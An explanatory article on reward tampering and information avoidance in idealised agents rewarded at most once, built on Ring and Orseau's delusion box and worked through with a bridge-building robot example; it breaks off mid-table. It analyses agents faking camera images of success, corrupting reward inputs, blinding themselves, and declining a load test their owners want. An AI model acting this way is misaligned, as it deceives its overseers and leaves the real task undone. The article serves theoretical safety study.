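# Reward tampering and information avoidance in agents rewarded at most once

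## What a one-time reward is, and the agent model used to study it

A one-time reward is a reward that an artificial agent can earn at most once. Most research on reward in artificial intelligence deals with agents that collect reward repeatedly and try to make the total large. Goals such as finishing a bridge or proving a theorem are different because there is nothing more to collect once they are achieved. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued that limiting the reward in this way does not help much, even though an agent that can only ever gain a small, fixed amount might seem safer. They claimed that if the agent can control its own inputs, it will fake the evidence of success, and it may have to blind itself to the world to do so.

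They presented the paper at AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence, together with a companion paper on agents that can rewrite their own code. The two papers jointly won the conference's prize for theory, according to AGI-11's *Prizes* page. They address an older worry, known for decades as "wireheading" after experiments with electrodes in the brains of rats.

The example throughout is a robot on a riverbank with a camera and some building materials. It earns a single reward when the camera image shows a finished bridge. Whether it builds the bridge depends on exactly what "when the image shows" means and on how the robot chooses its actions.

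### The loop of actions and observations

The model consists of an agent and an environment. At each step, the agent outputs an action and the environment then returns an observation. For the robot, an action is a command to its motors and an observation is a camera image. The history, written *h*, is the sequence of actions and observations so far, and |*h*| is its length in steps. The history is the only information the agent has about the environment, so the robot can take the river and the girders into account only through their effects on its camera images.

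The agent does not know which environment it is in. Ring and Orseau represent every candidate environment as a computer program *q* that takes in actions and puts out observations, and they give the agent a prior, ρ(*q*), which is the probability it assigns to each program at the outset. As the history grows, programs that would have produced different observations drop out. The probability of a history, ρ(*h*), is the sum over the programs still consistent with it. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, writes out how a prediction follows, where *ha* means the history *h* followed by action *a*, and *hao* means the same with observation *o* added:

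$$\rho(o \mid ha) = \frac{\rho(hao)}{\sum_{o'} \rho(hao')}$$

Suppose the programs consistent with the robot's history have a combined weight of 1/2. If the robot now lowers a girder, programs with a combined weight of 3/8 produce an image of the girder in place, and programs with a combined weight of 1/8 produce an image of it in the river. The robot therefore assigns probability 3/4 to the first image and 1/4 to the second. Each program is deterministic, so the robot is uncertain only about which program is the true one.

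Two more ingredients complete the agent. The utility function *u* assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every history. The horizon function *w*(*t*, *k*) is the discount: it sets how much utility at a future step *k* counts for an agent choosing at step *t*. Ring and Orseau then define the agent's behaviour with three equations, in which *t* = |*h*| + 1 is the step about to happen:

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a} \; v_t(ha) \qquad (1)$$

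$$v_t(ha) := \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao) \qquad (2)$$

$$v_t(h) := w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a} v_t(ha) \qquad (3)$$

In equation (1), the agent chooses the action with the highest value. Equation (2) defines the value of an action as an average over the observations that might follow it, weighted by their predicted probabilities. Equation (3) defines the value of a history as the discounted utility at that step plus the value of the best action available next. Because (2) and (3) refer to each other, the calculation runs forward through every possible future. Hibbard compares it to a giant game of chess in which the agent picks its best move and the environment replies at random.

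The design is a variation on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general learning agent. AIXI gives a program of |*q*| bits the prior weight 2<sup>−|*q*|</sup>, so shorter programs count for more. Its utility is a reward that arrives with each observation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments under that prior, though another agent may well do better in a particular environment. Nobody can run AIXI, because no program can always determine whether another program will halt.

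Ring and Orseau chose that idealisation because, they argue, only an incomputable agent can be guaranteed to find the best strategy. They also define a variant of each agent that already knows the true environment. They expect the learning version to converge to this variant, but they do not prove it. They present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", with proofs only where they had them. The model can therefore be used to work out which strategy a given utility function favours when planning is perfect. A limited machine with the same utility function might never find that strategy.

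### The goal-seeking agent

What Ring and Orseau call the goal-seeking agent is the agent of equations (1) to (3) with a particular utility function and a particular discount:

$$u(h) = g(o_1, \dots, o_{|h|}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the goal is achieved at time } |h| \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} u(h_t) \le 1, \qquad w(t,k) = 2^{\,t-k}$$

The function *g* is a fixed test whose only input is the sequence of observations, not the actions. Two histories with the same camera images therefore have the same utility, whatever the robot did to produce those images.

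The test also has to use the whole sequence of images, not just the latest one. A bridge visible at step 40 is normally still visible at step 41, so a test of single images would give the reward twice, which the condition on the sum forbids.

That condition makes the value equations much simpler than they look. In any possible future at most one term is different from zero, so the value of an action before the goal has been reached comes down to

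$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{k \ge t} 2^{\,t-k}\, \Pr(\text{goal achieved at step } k),$$

where the probabilities assume that the agent goes on to make its best choices. The value never exceeds 1. Success at the next observation is worth 1, success one step later 1/2, and so on down. This can make the agent reckless. Say the robot can build carefully and be certain of the right image at the third observation from now, or it can drop the whole span into place at once, which works with probability 0.3 and otherwise ruins the site for good. Careful building is worth 1/4. The gamble is worth 0.3, so the robot gambles, although it will lose the bridge seven times in ten.

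Discounting usually keeps an endless sum of utilities finite, as Hibbard explains. Here the sum is already finite, so the discount only favours earlier success. Ring and Orseau say they chose it to favour shorter histories. Delaying success by sixty steps cuts its weight by a factor of 2<sup>60</sup>, more than a billion billion, but the robot will still pursue it if the only alternative is no success at all. The ranking of plans is also stable, because each step that passes doubles the weights of all future steps.

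Unlike the goal-seeking agent, the reinforcement-learning agent in the same paper can be rewarded repeatedly. It observes a reward between 0 and 1 along with some other information about the environment, and its utility at each step is the reward it has just received. Its horizon function gives full weight to every step up to a fixed distance *m* ahead and none to later ones. The reward at any one step has the same maximum as the goal-seeking agent's, but the rewards can add up to 100 when *m* = 99.

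What sets the goal-seeking agent apart is that it can be rewarded at most once, not that its reward is rare. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) points out that AIXI's rewards can also be very scarce, for instance +1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing and 0 at all other times. However, an agent rewarded this way can still play another game and be rewarded again.

The two agents also differ in where their reward comes from. The reinforcement-learning agent receives it as a number alongside its other information, and in principle that number could change while the rest of the observation stayed the same. The goal-seeking agent computes its reward by applying *g* to its observations, so the robot's reward depends on the same images that inform it about the river. Using this more general kind of utility function departed somewhat from AIXI, whose theory Hutter built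 around rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has since extended the theory to a wide class of utility functions and proved that an optimal policy exists when the utility function is continuous.

### Three readings of "once"

The inequality in the definition only limits the total reward to at most 1. It does not determine which step earns the reward, and at least two rules for choosing that step satisfy it.

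Under one rule, *paid on first success*, the robot's utility is 1 at the first step at which the image passes the test and 0 at every other step, so later events can't add to the reward or cancel it. Under the other rule, *judged at the end*, the utility is 1 at a final date *T* if the image passes the test then. An earlier image of a finished bridge gives the robot no utility by itself.

Ring and Orseau do not discuss the choice, but their discount suggests that they had first success in mind. If the judgment always falls at step *T*, the discount multiplies every plan's value by the same factor, 2<sup>*t*−*T*</sup>, so the preference for shorter histories does not affect which plan is best. A robot judged at the end therefore maximises the probability of having the right image at step *T*, and in the gamble above it would build carefully as long as three steps remained.

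Both rules apply to images. The goal can also be *defined on the state of the world*, so that the robot earns its utility when a finished bridge stands across the river, whatever the camera shows. This matches what the people who commissioned the bridge care about, and it can be combined with either rule about timing. But it takes the agent outside Ring and Orseau's definition, because the state of the world is not a function of the observations. The robot would have to use its history to estimate the probability that the bridge exists. Hibbard's case for starting from histories is that they contain all the information an agent has about an outcome, so they are the most general thing it can value.

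The three readings give different results as soon as anything goes wrong. In the cases below, the final date is step 100. In the last column, the reward comes at the first step when the bridge is really standing.

| What happens | Paid on first success (image) | Judged at the end (image) | Defined on the state of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot finishes the bridge in view of the camera at step 40; a flood carries it off at step 60 | 1, at step 40 | 0 | 1, at step 40 |
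| The robot builds nothing and tapes a photograph of a bridge over the lens from step 5 onwards | 1, at step 5 | 1, at step 100 | 0 |
| The lens breaks at step 30; the robot finishes the bridge at step 40 | 0 | 0 | 1, at step 40 |

### Tampering, gaming and wireheading

The photograph over the lens is a case of reward tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the reward a designer intends, which tracks the task, from the reward the agent observes. A reward process connects the two. It typically includes an implemented reward function and some means of gathering its input data. An agent tampers when it influences this process in a way that weakens or breaks the link with the intended task. It can change the function, as the robot would if it rewrote the code that tests its images, or corrupt the function's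 inputs. In the paper, for example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its satellite receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving.

In the paper's terms, tampering is an instrumental goal for an agent if the agent can tamper and doing so raises the reward it observes. This does not require anything like an intention to deceive.

Exploiting a badly written task is a different failure from tampering. Suppose the test accepts any image with an unbroken line from one bank to the other, and the robot stretches a cable across the river. The camera is accurate and nobody has touched the code, but the test rewards the wrong thing. A better test would have rejected the cable. Everitt and colleagues call this gaming and distinguish it from tampering, although the distinction is not clean, since they also describe the corruption of inputs as a variety of gaming.

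They count input as corrupted if the agent has changed the relation between its observations and the task-relevant features of the world beyond the range the designer allowed for. Some changes are harmless. For example, a robot that turns its head changes how its images relate to the river. A camera with a photograph in front of it is still working perfectly in a sense, because it shows whatever is in front of it, but its image no longer depends on whether there is a bridge.

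"Wireheading" is the older and looser word. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, traces it to an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which a rat pushed a bar that sent current through a wire into its brain's reward centre. He regards the comparison as exact for a reinforcement-learning agent that uses the delusion box to raise its own reward signal. The delusion box is a device in Ring and Orseau's model that lets an agent alter its observations before receiving them. For agents without a reward signal, he treats the word as a natural extension. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, applies it more generally to the integrity of a machine's reward or utility function, while Everitt and colleagues mention it as a name for tampering with the reward function or its output.

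The goal-seeking agent is one of the agents for which Hibbard's parallel is inexact. In the basic version of the model, the agent's code, including the test *g*, cannot change, and there is no reward signal to increase. The robot can affect only the stream of images going into the test.

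## Why an agent paid once still tampers with its inputs

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the most obvious motive for tampering, which applies to agents that collect reward repeatedly: an agent in control of its reward process could get the maximum at every step, forever, even if it never found a way to do what people asked. The robot on the riverbank lacks this motive because its reward can never exceed 1, so it has nothing left to collect after its first success. It can still gain by tampering, because its expected reward depends on how soon and how likely it is to succeed, and faking can improve both. A common assumption about the bonuses that designers add to help an agent learn therefore doesn't carry over to the robot. As Metoyer (2026) describes it in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, the assumption is that an agent should gain nothing by gaming a signal that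 can only ever yield a fixed amount.

### How the delusion box works

Ring and Orseau's delusion box stands for any mechanism that lets an agent directly change its own inputs. They split the environment into an inner environment, which contains the river, the girders and the camera, and the box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent. Every observation passes through the box.

At each step the agent outputs an action with two parts, *a<sub>t</sub>* = ⟨*d<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub><sup>e</sup>*⟩. The second part is an ordinary command, such as an instruction to the robot's motors, and it goes to the inner environment. The first part is a program for the box. The inner environment responds to the command with an observation *o<sub>t</sub><sup>e</sup>*, the image the camera has really taken. The box runs the program on that image, and the agent receives the result:

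$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The program starts as the identity function, which leaves every image unchanged. At any step, the robot can replace it with a program that brightens the image, or one that ignores the image and returns a picture of a finished bridge. Returning that picture has the same effect as the photograph taped over the lens. Ring and Orseau also assume that the inner environment can't read the program, so nothing on the riverbank reacts to the faking. They made this assumption for simplicity and to emphasise how much control an agent has over its immediate surroundings.

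The robot's predictions fully account for the program it has just installed, so the box does not fool it. But the test *g* does not depend on the robot's actions, so a picture that the robot chose passes just as well as one the camera took.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) later narrowed the device to one that alters only the reward. Its "self-delusion function" converts an inner reward, which the agent never sees, into the reward it observes. If a sensor is stuck at 1, for example, the function returns 1 for every inner reward. The function is part of the environment's state, which the agent's actions can change. The goal-seeking agent, by contrast, has to replace the images themselves, so it can no longer see the river.

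### Statement 1: an agent with repeated rewards

Ring and Orseau first apply the box to the reinforcement-learning agent, which receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. In Statement 1, they claim that this agent will use the box. It can program the box to output a constant reward of 1, so the only question is how confident it must be that the box exists.

Write *P* for P(DB), the probability that the agent assigns to there being a delusion box in its environment, and *r* for the average reward it expects from honest work. Per step, the two options are worth

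$$v_{\text{box}} \ge P \cdot 1, \qquad v_{\text{honest}} \le P \cdot r + (1-P)\cdot 1 = 1 - P(1-r).$$

The first bound is pessimistic about faking, since it counts nothing for the case in which the agent tries the box and there isn't one. The second is very generous to honest work: if there is no box, it credits the honest agent with the full reward at every step. Faking is certainly better once *P* exceeds 1 − *P*(1 − *r*), which rearranges to

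$$P > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

The threshold is 2/3 when *r* = 0.5 and about 0.91 when *r* = 0.9, so an agent that does well honestly needs more confidence before it switches.

Ring and Orseau claim only that the agent uses the box "no later than" this point. It may well do so sooner. If honest work brings in *r* on average whether or not there is a box, the comparison is simply between *P* and *r*, and the threshold for *r* = 0.5 drops from 2/3 to 1/2. (That variant is not in their paper.)

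Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a similar result that doesn't involve uncertainty about the box. They assume that in every state the agent can tamper for an expected reward of 1, while no honest action yields more than some *r* < 1. An agent that acts honestly for one step therefore loses at least 1 − *r* compared with tampering, whatever its discount factor.

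Their proof does not carry over to a one-time reward, though it is easy to work out what replaces it. Suppose an honest action has probability *r* of passing the test at the next observation, and that the robot can still fake success one step later if it fails. Let γ be the weight of a reward that arrives one step later. Faking now is worth 1, and the honest action is worth *r* + (1 − *r*)γ, so honesty costs

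$$(1-r)(1-\gamma).$$

For *r* = 0.5, this loss is 0.25 when each step of delay halves the reward, but only 0.005 when each step reduces it by one per cent. An agent with repeated rewards loses 0.5 in both cases because it can never recover the reward it missed, whereas the robot gets its reward late.

### Statement 2: an agent with a single reward

Ring and Orseau's Statement 2, that the goal-seeking agent will use the box too, also depends on the delay. Let *m* be the smallest number of further observations that can satisfy the test, and let *n* be the number of steps the robot needs to satisfy it by building. Since *m* is the minimum, *n* is at least *m*. The robot can program the box to output the shortest passing sequence immediately.

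Ring and Orseau weight success after *k* steps by 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. (Their own discount function gives twice that, but the factor of two cancels.) They also let honest work succeed for certain, with or without a box. The values are then

$$v_{\text{box}} \ge P \cdot 2^{-m}, \qquad v_{\text{honest}} \le 2^{-n},$$

and the robot fakes no later than when

$$P > 2^{\,m-n}.$$

Suppose the test requires a finished bridge in two successive images, and the robot would need five steps to obtain them by building. With *m* = 2 and *n* = 5, the threshold is 2<sup>−3</sup>, or 1/8, so the robot tries to use the box even if it thinks the probability that the box exists is only slightly above 1/8.

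The threshold is tiny for longer projects. If building takes 60 steps and faking still takes two, the threshold is 2<sup>−58</sup>, or about 3.5 in a billion billion. The size of the reward doesn't affect the threshold, because dividing the reward by a thousand divides both values by a thousand.

Ring and Orseau stop at this formula. The variations below use their equations but are not in their paper.

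To begin with, their lower bound counts a failed attempt as worth nothing, although the robot could simply start building afterwards. If the two images come out wrong and the robot then builds for five steps, it succeeds after seven. Faking first is better when

$$P\cdot 2^{-2} + (1-P)\cdot 2^{-7} > 2^{-5},$$

which gives *P* > 3/31, or a little under 0.10. The first wrong image is actually enough to tell the robot that the box is missing. If it gives up at that point, it loses only one step and the threshold drops to 1/15.

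Halving the reward at every step is an extreme discount. Metoyer's experiments use a milder factor of 0.99 per step, which changes the condition without a fallback to *P* > 0.99<sup>*n*−*m*</sup>. For *m* = 2 and *n* = 5, the threshold rises from 1/8 to about 0.97, so the robot has to be nearly certain of the box before it risks the whole reward to save three steps.

The fallback matters much more to a patient robot. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and building as the second option, the threshold is about 0.39. As the discount factor approaches 1, the threshold tends to *m*/*n*, here 2/5, because the robot is then just minimising the expected time to success, which is *m* + (1 − *P*)*n* steps if it fakes first and *n* steps if it builds.

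The robot gains little from this, however. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, faking is worth only 0.029 more than building, even if the robot is certain of the box. The difference is 0.219 when the discount factor is one half. With no discount, both plans are worth 1. Ring and Orseau's agent breaks ties lexicographically, so whether it built the bridge would depend on the arbitrary order of its actions. The published result therefore depends on the fake being faster, and a robot that does not discount delayed reward has no reason to prefer the fake if building is certain to work.

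This also suggests how little a designer would have to change to stop the tampering. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) discusses a limit on the reward of an agent that makes paperclips. The limit caps what the agent can gain by tampering but doesn't change how much production it loses, and in some cases this alone is enough to stop the tampering. The robot's reward already has a cap, but in Ring and Orseau's model it loses nothing by a successful fake. Suppose a penalty were subtracted from its reward whenever it reprogrammed the box to show a bridge. At 0.99 per step, with *P* = 1, a penalty above 0.03 would be enough to make it build. Under halving, the penalty would have to exceed 0.21875.

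Metoyer finds that penalties of a similar size stop tampering in a small grid world with the same 0.99 discount. The agent there earns a reward for reaching a goal and a bounded bonus for relieving simulated needs. It can also reset those needs by tampering. The optimal policy stops tampering once the penalty per use exceeds 0.0114 or 0.035, depending on how fast the needs grow. The resemblance is loose because the optimal policy in that world reaches the goal whatever the penalty, so tampering only supplements the work, whereas the robot's fake replaces it.

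### When honest work may fail

So far the robot has been a perfect builder. Now let building succeed only with probability *q*, and suppose the robot has the opportunity for just one attempt, either to fake or to build. It fakes when

$$P > q\,\gamma^{\,n-m}.$$

Without a discount (γ = 1), the condition is *P* > *q*. The same condition applies for any discount if faking takes as long as building. In either case, a robot that completes six bridges in ten and is 90 per cent sure of the box will fake the image because faking is more reliable, even if it saves no time.

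More often, the robot could try both methods in turn. Without a discount, the order doesn't matter, because the robot succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*) either way, which is 0.96 in this example. It might build first, but it will still turn to the box if the bridge falls down. With a discount only slightly below 1, it starts with whichever method has the greater chance of success per step, so it fakes first when *P*/*m* exceeds *q*/*n*.

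The thresholds below are for *m* = 2 and *n* = 5. Only the 1/8 comes from Ring and Orseau's formula. In the rows with a second attempt, the robot fakes first if *P* is above the threshold and builds first if it is below.

| Chance that building succeeds | Attempts allowed | Threshold at 1/2 per step | Threshold at 0.99 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.97 |
| 1 | Both, in either order | 3/31 ≈ 0.097 | 0.39 |
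| 0.5 | One | 1/16 ≈ 0.063 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | Both, in either order | 3/62 ≈ 0.048 | 0.20 |

Only reliability matters to a robot judged at the end, and such a robot can also combine the two methods. The box's program takes the camera's image as its input, so the robot could spend its time building and then, at the final date, install a program that leaves a passing image alone and replaces any other with a picture of a bridge. If installing the program doesn't interfere with the work, this again succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*), and the owners may get a real bridge. But as *P* approaches 1, building adds almost nothing to the chance of success, and even a small penalty for lifting girders would be enough to make the robot stop building.

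### What the argument takes for granted

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. He also points out that the arguments work for any way of assigning probabilities to histories, so they don't rely on peculiarities of AIXI. The algebra is sound if one accepts the bounds, but whether the bounds apply needs more scrutiny and depends on three assumptions.

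The first is that the agent believes the box exists. The robot does not know in advance that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored its environment and that *P* is "as high as needed". This skips the difficulty of how the robot would learn about the box. As long as the box runs the identity function, the robot gets the same images as it would without a box, so it learns nothing about the box by working honestly. It has to try the box, and an agent that maximises expected reward will use steps to do so only if *P* is already high enough. In the five-step example, a robot whose initial *P* is below 1/15 builds the bridge and never learns whether it could have faked the image.

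The initial value of *P* depends on the prior. Under AIXI's prior, if describing a working box adds *b* bits to a program, that program has 2<sup>−*b*</sup> times the weight of the same program without the box. If these were the only two candidates, *P* would be roughly 2<sup>−*b*</sup>, and Ring and Orseau's threshold of 2<sup>−(*n*−*m*)</sup> would be met when *n* − *m* exceeded *b*. A box that takes 40 extra bits to describe would be worth trying once it saved about 40 steps. This estimate is rough because it ignores every other program, including those in which the same command wrecks the site. But it suggests that long projects are more vulnerable to tampering than short ones, even if the agent has not explored beforehand.

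Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent with a more basic uncertainty, since it has to learn from its observations what its goal is. When it receives a large reward, it may conclude that people were satisfied by a certain state of the world, or by the sending of the reward itself. They argue that no observation can refute the second hypothesis, and that this gives the agent an incentive to intervene in its own reward. The robot's position is simpler because its test is fixed. It has no doubt about what counts as success, and one attempt at faking is enough to show whether the box works.

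The second assumption is that the goal is a test applied to the robot's observations. If the robot's utility depended instead on whether a bridge was standing, a faked image would add no utility, however certain the robot was that the box would produce it. Hibbard's remedy drops this assumption by computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world.

The third is that faking is shorter than doing the real task. Ring and Orseau say that their condition is "easily satisfiable" once *m* is smaller than *n*. If *m* equals *n*, their threshold is 1, which no probability can exceed. In the bridge example, faking is clearly shorter, because making a picture of a bridge takes far less work than building one.

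### A goal that the agent cannot fake

Some goals do not have that gap. Suppose an agent earns its single reward when its observations spell out a valid proof of a particular theorem, and the test *g* checks every line. The agent can make the box display any text, but only a valid proof will pass, so the program it gives the box must either contain a proof or compute one. If the theorem has no proof, the box cannot earn the agent its reward.

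The agent may still use the box. Ring and Orseau's agent is not computable, and it compares all possible programs before each action without using any steps. It has the proof before its first action, so sending the proof through the box could be quicker than writing it out in front of the camera. Statement 2 still applies to those few steps. However, the observations contain a real proof, which anyone who reads the agent's history can use.

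A computer that has to search for the proof gains even less from the box, because the search would take up nearly all its time and the box would not shorten it. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, Orseau called proof search extremely complicated. He gave this as one of his doubts about the Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement.

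In the same interview, MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau said that rewards are easy to fake but knowledge is not, because an agent already knows whatever it puts into its own observations. He added, while stressing that he wasn't certain, that seeking knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal with this property. The proof goal looks like a counterexample, even if a proof counts as a kind of knowledge. The knowledge-seeking agent that he and Ring defined gains utility by ruling out programs that might be its environment, and a proof of a theorem about prime numbers rules out none of them.

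The proof goal resists faking because the evidence is the thing the designer wants. The same is true of finding the factors of a large number or a timetable that satisfies a list of constraints, provided the test checks the full answer. This property is easy to lose. For example, if the test checks for a green light on a separate proof checker instead of checking the proof, the agent can pass with only a picture of a green light.

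## When the agent gives up information about the world

A robot that fakes its camera image gains nothing from ignorance itself. It loses sight of the river only because the fake image replaces the real one. An agent can also decline to look because of what it might learn, even if it has no delusion box and has never faked anything.

### Blindness as a by-product

An agent can sometimes tamper with its reward without losing information about the world. The reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of its observation unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and receive information from the world. In one of their special cases, the rest of the observation includes the true reward, so the agent can see what it would have received without tampering.

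The goal-seeking agent has no separate reward to overwrite, so Ring and Orseau conclude that it blinds itself.

The test determines how long a robot that fakes the bridge must go without real images. If the test requires a bridge in two successive images, the robot loses two images. If the robot is judged at the end, it may need a fake only on the final date and can watch the river until then. If the test requires a bridge in every image for a year, the robot has to do without its camera for a year.

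The blindness doesn't have to be complete either, because the box's program can keep some of what the real image contains. Suppose 1,024 different images would pass the test. The robot could write a program that picks one of them according to what the camera sees, which would preserve up to ten bits of information at each step. Ring and Orseau allow for such cases, saying only that the fake must replace the real observation "in the general case". However, the robot has a reason to write this more elaborate program only if the information helps it obtain its reward. Otherwise the program has the same value as a simpler one, and the robot chooses between them by the arbitrary order of its actions.

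### An agent that gains by avoiding surprises

Ring and Orseau make the same claim about a third agent, the prediction-seeking agent. Its utility is 1 at each step where it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 otherwise, so it can collect utility repeatedly. It always predicts the observation that is most probable given its history, and it tries to maximise the number of correct predictions up to its horizon.

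Statement 3 is that this agent will use the delusion box. The argument for it relies on a limit on the agent's prediction errors. In the simplest case, an observation has only two possible values, and a wrong prediction eliminates at least half the weight of the remaining candidate programs. The true program *q* is never eliminated, so the agent can make at most −log<sub>2</sub> ρ(*q*) errors. If *q* has a prior weight of 2<sup>−30</sup>, the limit is 30 errors.

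The true program is only one of many that contain a delusion box, and their combined weight might be 2<sup>−10</sup>. By Ring and Orseau's reasoning, the agent then needs only about ten errors to become convinced that it has a box, whichever of them is true. Once programs with a box make up more than half of the remaining weight, the agent makes the box produce a predictable sequence, such as the same image forever. It avoids up to 20 further errors it might have made while learning how the river behaves.

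In this example, the box saves the agent few errors, at most 20 over its entire existence, because an honest predictor soon gets everything right in a simple world. The argument is stronger if the environment is highly complex, as Ring and Orseau assume the real one to be, because an honest predictor's errors could then continue past the agent's horizon.

This agent risks a prediction error whenever it learns from an observation, because an observation can teach it something only if it was not already certain what it would see. It therefore couldn't use the trick of preserving ten bits in each fake image, since it would have to guess them. Ring and Orseau describe a "cruel dilemma" that arises when the environment can alter the agent's code: the agent needs information to survive longer, but gaining information means making prediction errors. They suspect that the agent will find the box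 "quite appealing". The goal-seeking robot, by contrast, can look at the river first and fake the image later, although this means a delay.

### Why free information normally helps

It is harder to see why an agent would decline to collect free evidence. A theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 seems to rule this out. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) summarises Good as proving that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Frank Ramsey had sketched the idea in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson made a similar argument in 1931.

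Suppose the robot's reward depends on whether a bridge really stands. The riverbed is equally likely to be rock or sand. Steel piles succeed with probability 0.9 on rock and 0.3 on sand, and a wide footing succeeds with probability 0.5 on rock and 0.8 on sand. If the robot has to choose now, it picks the footing and succeeds with probability 0.65. If it can first probe the riverbed without penalty, it uses piles on rock and a footing on sand, and succeeds with probability 0.85. A probe that is right only 80 per cent of the time still raises the probability to 0.76, and a useless one leaves it at 0.65.

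Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the general proof. Let *U*(*a*, *s*) be the utility of act *a* in state *s* of the world, and let *e* stand for the possible results of the observation. The value of choosing now and the value of observing first are

$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_e \sum_s \Pr(e,s)\,U(a,s), \qquad V_{\text{look}} = \sum_e \max_a \sum_s \Pr(e,s)\,U(a,s).$$

The expressions differ only in the order of the maximum and the sum over results. An agent that looks first can choose the best act for each result, while an agent that chooses now must use one act for all of them. The agent that looks first could still choose that same act for every result, so looking first cannot have a lower expected value.

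The theorem depends on the meaning of "free", which in Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* excludes any loss of money, time or opportunity. A robot whose reward halves at each step would not spend a step on the perfect probe, because 0.85 a step later is worth only 0.425 now. This is ordinary impatience, since the robot would use the probe if its discount factor were 0.99.

Looking must also not change anything that the success of the acts depends on. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up.

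The proof also assumes that the agent will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act, and that it knows in advance it will do both. Ahmed and Salow add a subtler problem, which arises if the agent can't tell exactly what evidence it has received. For example, someone who glances at an unmarked clock may learn only that the hand is within one position of where it actually points. If it points to an odd number, two of the three remaining candidates are even, so the glance makes a losing bet on "even" look attractive. Ring and Orseau's agents have none of these defects, because they record every observation exactly, update by the rules of probability, and plan on the basis that they will continue to do so.

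Writing utility as *U*(*a*, *s*), without the observation's result *e*, assumes that *e* makes no further difference to utility once the act and the state are fixed. This is the premise that can fail for such agents. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* states it explicitly and gives the example of a reader who could look up the villain before choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Finding out would spoil the novel, so the reader rationally prefers to choose without knowing.

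The premise fails in the same way when utility depends on observations or beliefs. Suppose the robot has taped a photograph of a bridge over its lens and will be judged on its last image. Removing the photograph to check the river may change the robot's reward from 1 to 0 without changing the river.

### A reward for being confident

An agent whose reward depends on its beliefs can have a reason to avoid information, even if it never fakes an image. Suppose the robot receives its single reward if, at the final date, it assigns a probability of at least 0.9 to the bridge standing. A designer might choose this rule because faking a picture would not help the robot earn the reward. The robot knows which program it gave the box, so seeing its own fake picture of a bridge doesn't make it more confident that the bridge is standing.

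The robot's belief is now 0.92, and it could run a load test that would move the belief to either 0.99 or 0.20. Before the test, the average of the possible later beliefs must equal the present belief. If *x* is the probability of the good result,

$$0.99\,x + 0.20\,(1-x) = 0.92, \qquad x = \frac{0.72}{0.79} \approx 0.911.$$

The robot is certain to get its reward without the test but has a 0.911 chance with it. The test would lower its expected reward by about 9 per cent, so it declines. Its owners would want the test, which would give the bad result in almost nine in ten cases where the bridge is not standing. If the robot had no other way to stop evidence from reaching it, it could use the delusion box to show itself a blank image until the final date.

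A robot rewarded for a standing bridge would behave differently. If it could do nothing about a bad result, its chance of success would be 0.92 whether it tested or not. If it could rebuild after a bad result, and the new bridge had a 0.8 probability of standing, the test would raise its chance of success to about 0.97. The confident robot gains nothing from this repair because a belief of 0.8 is still too low. Only a repair that restored its belief to 0.9 or more in time would remove its reason to avoid the test.

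The confident robot gets no reward if its belief stays at 0.5. A test that would move its belief to 0.95 or 0.05 gives it an even chance of reward, so it seeks the test.

The robot prefers a test that is just strong enough to convince it, which is not necessarily the most accurate one. A perfect test would take its belief to 1 or 0, each with probability 0.5. A lenient test that passes every sound bridge and one in nine unsound ones would take its belief to exactly 0.9 or to 0, and the chance of reaching 0.9 is 5/9, or about 0.56. No test can give a higher chance of reaching 0.9, because the average later belief would then exceed the robot's current belief of 0.5.

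Skyrms's account of Good's theorem explains why the robot's attitude to information changes at the threshold. If utility depends on the world, the value of the best available act is a convex function of the agent's probability. A convex curve never lies above the line segment joining two of its points, so spreading the probability out can't reduce the expected value. The confident robot's value function is instead a step function, equal to 0 below 0.9 and 1 from there on. Spreading the probability out can therefore raise the expected value if the robot starts below 0.9, but can reduce it if the robot starts at or above 0.9, because its probability might fall below the threshold.

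If the reward is *given on first success*, the robot receives it as soon as its belief reaches 0.9. A robot at 0.92 already has its reward and keeps it even if its belief later falls to 0.20. It no longer has a motive to avoid the load test, but it has no motive to run it either. Below 0.9, the robot still prefers lenient tests.

| Belief now | Beliefs the test can lead to | Expected reward without the test | With the test, judged at the end | With the test, paid on first success |
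|---|---|---|---|---|
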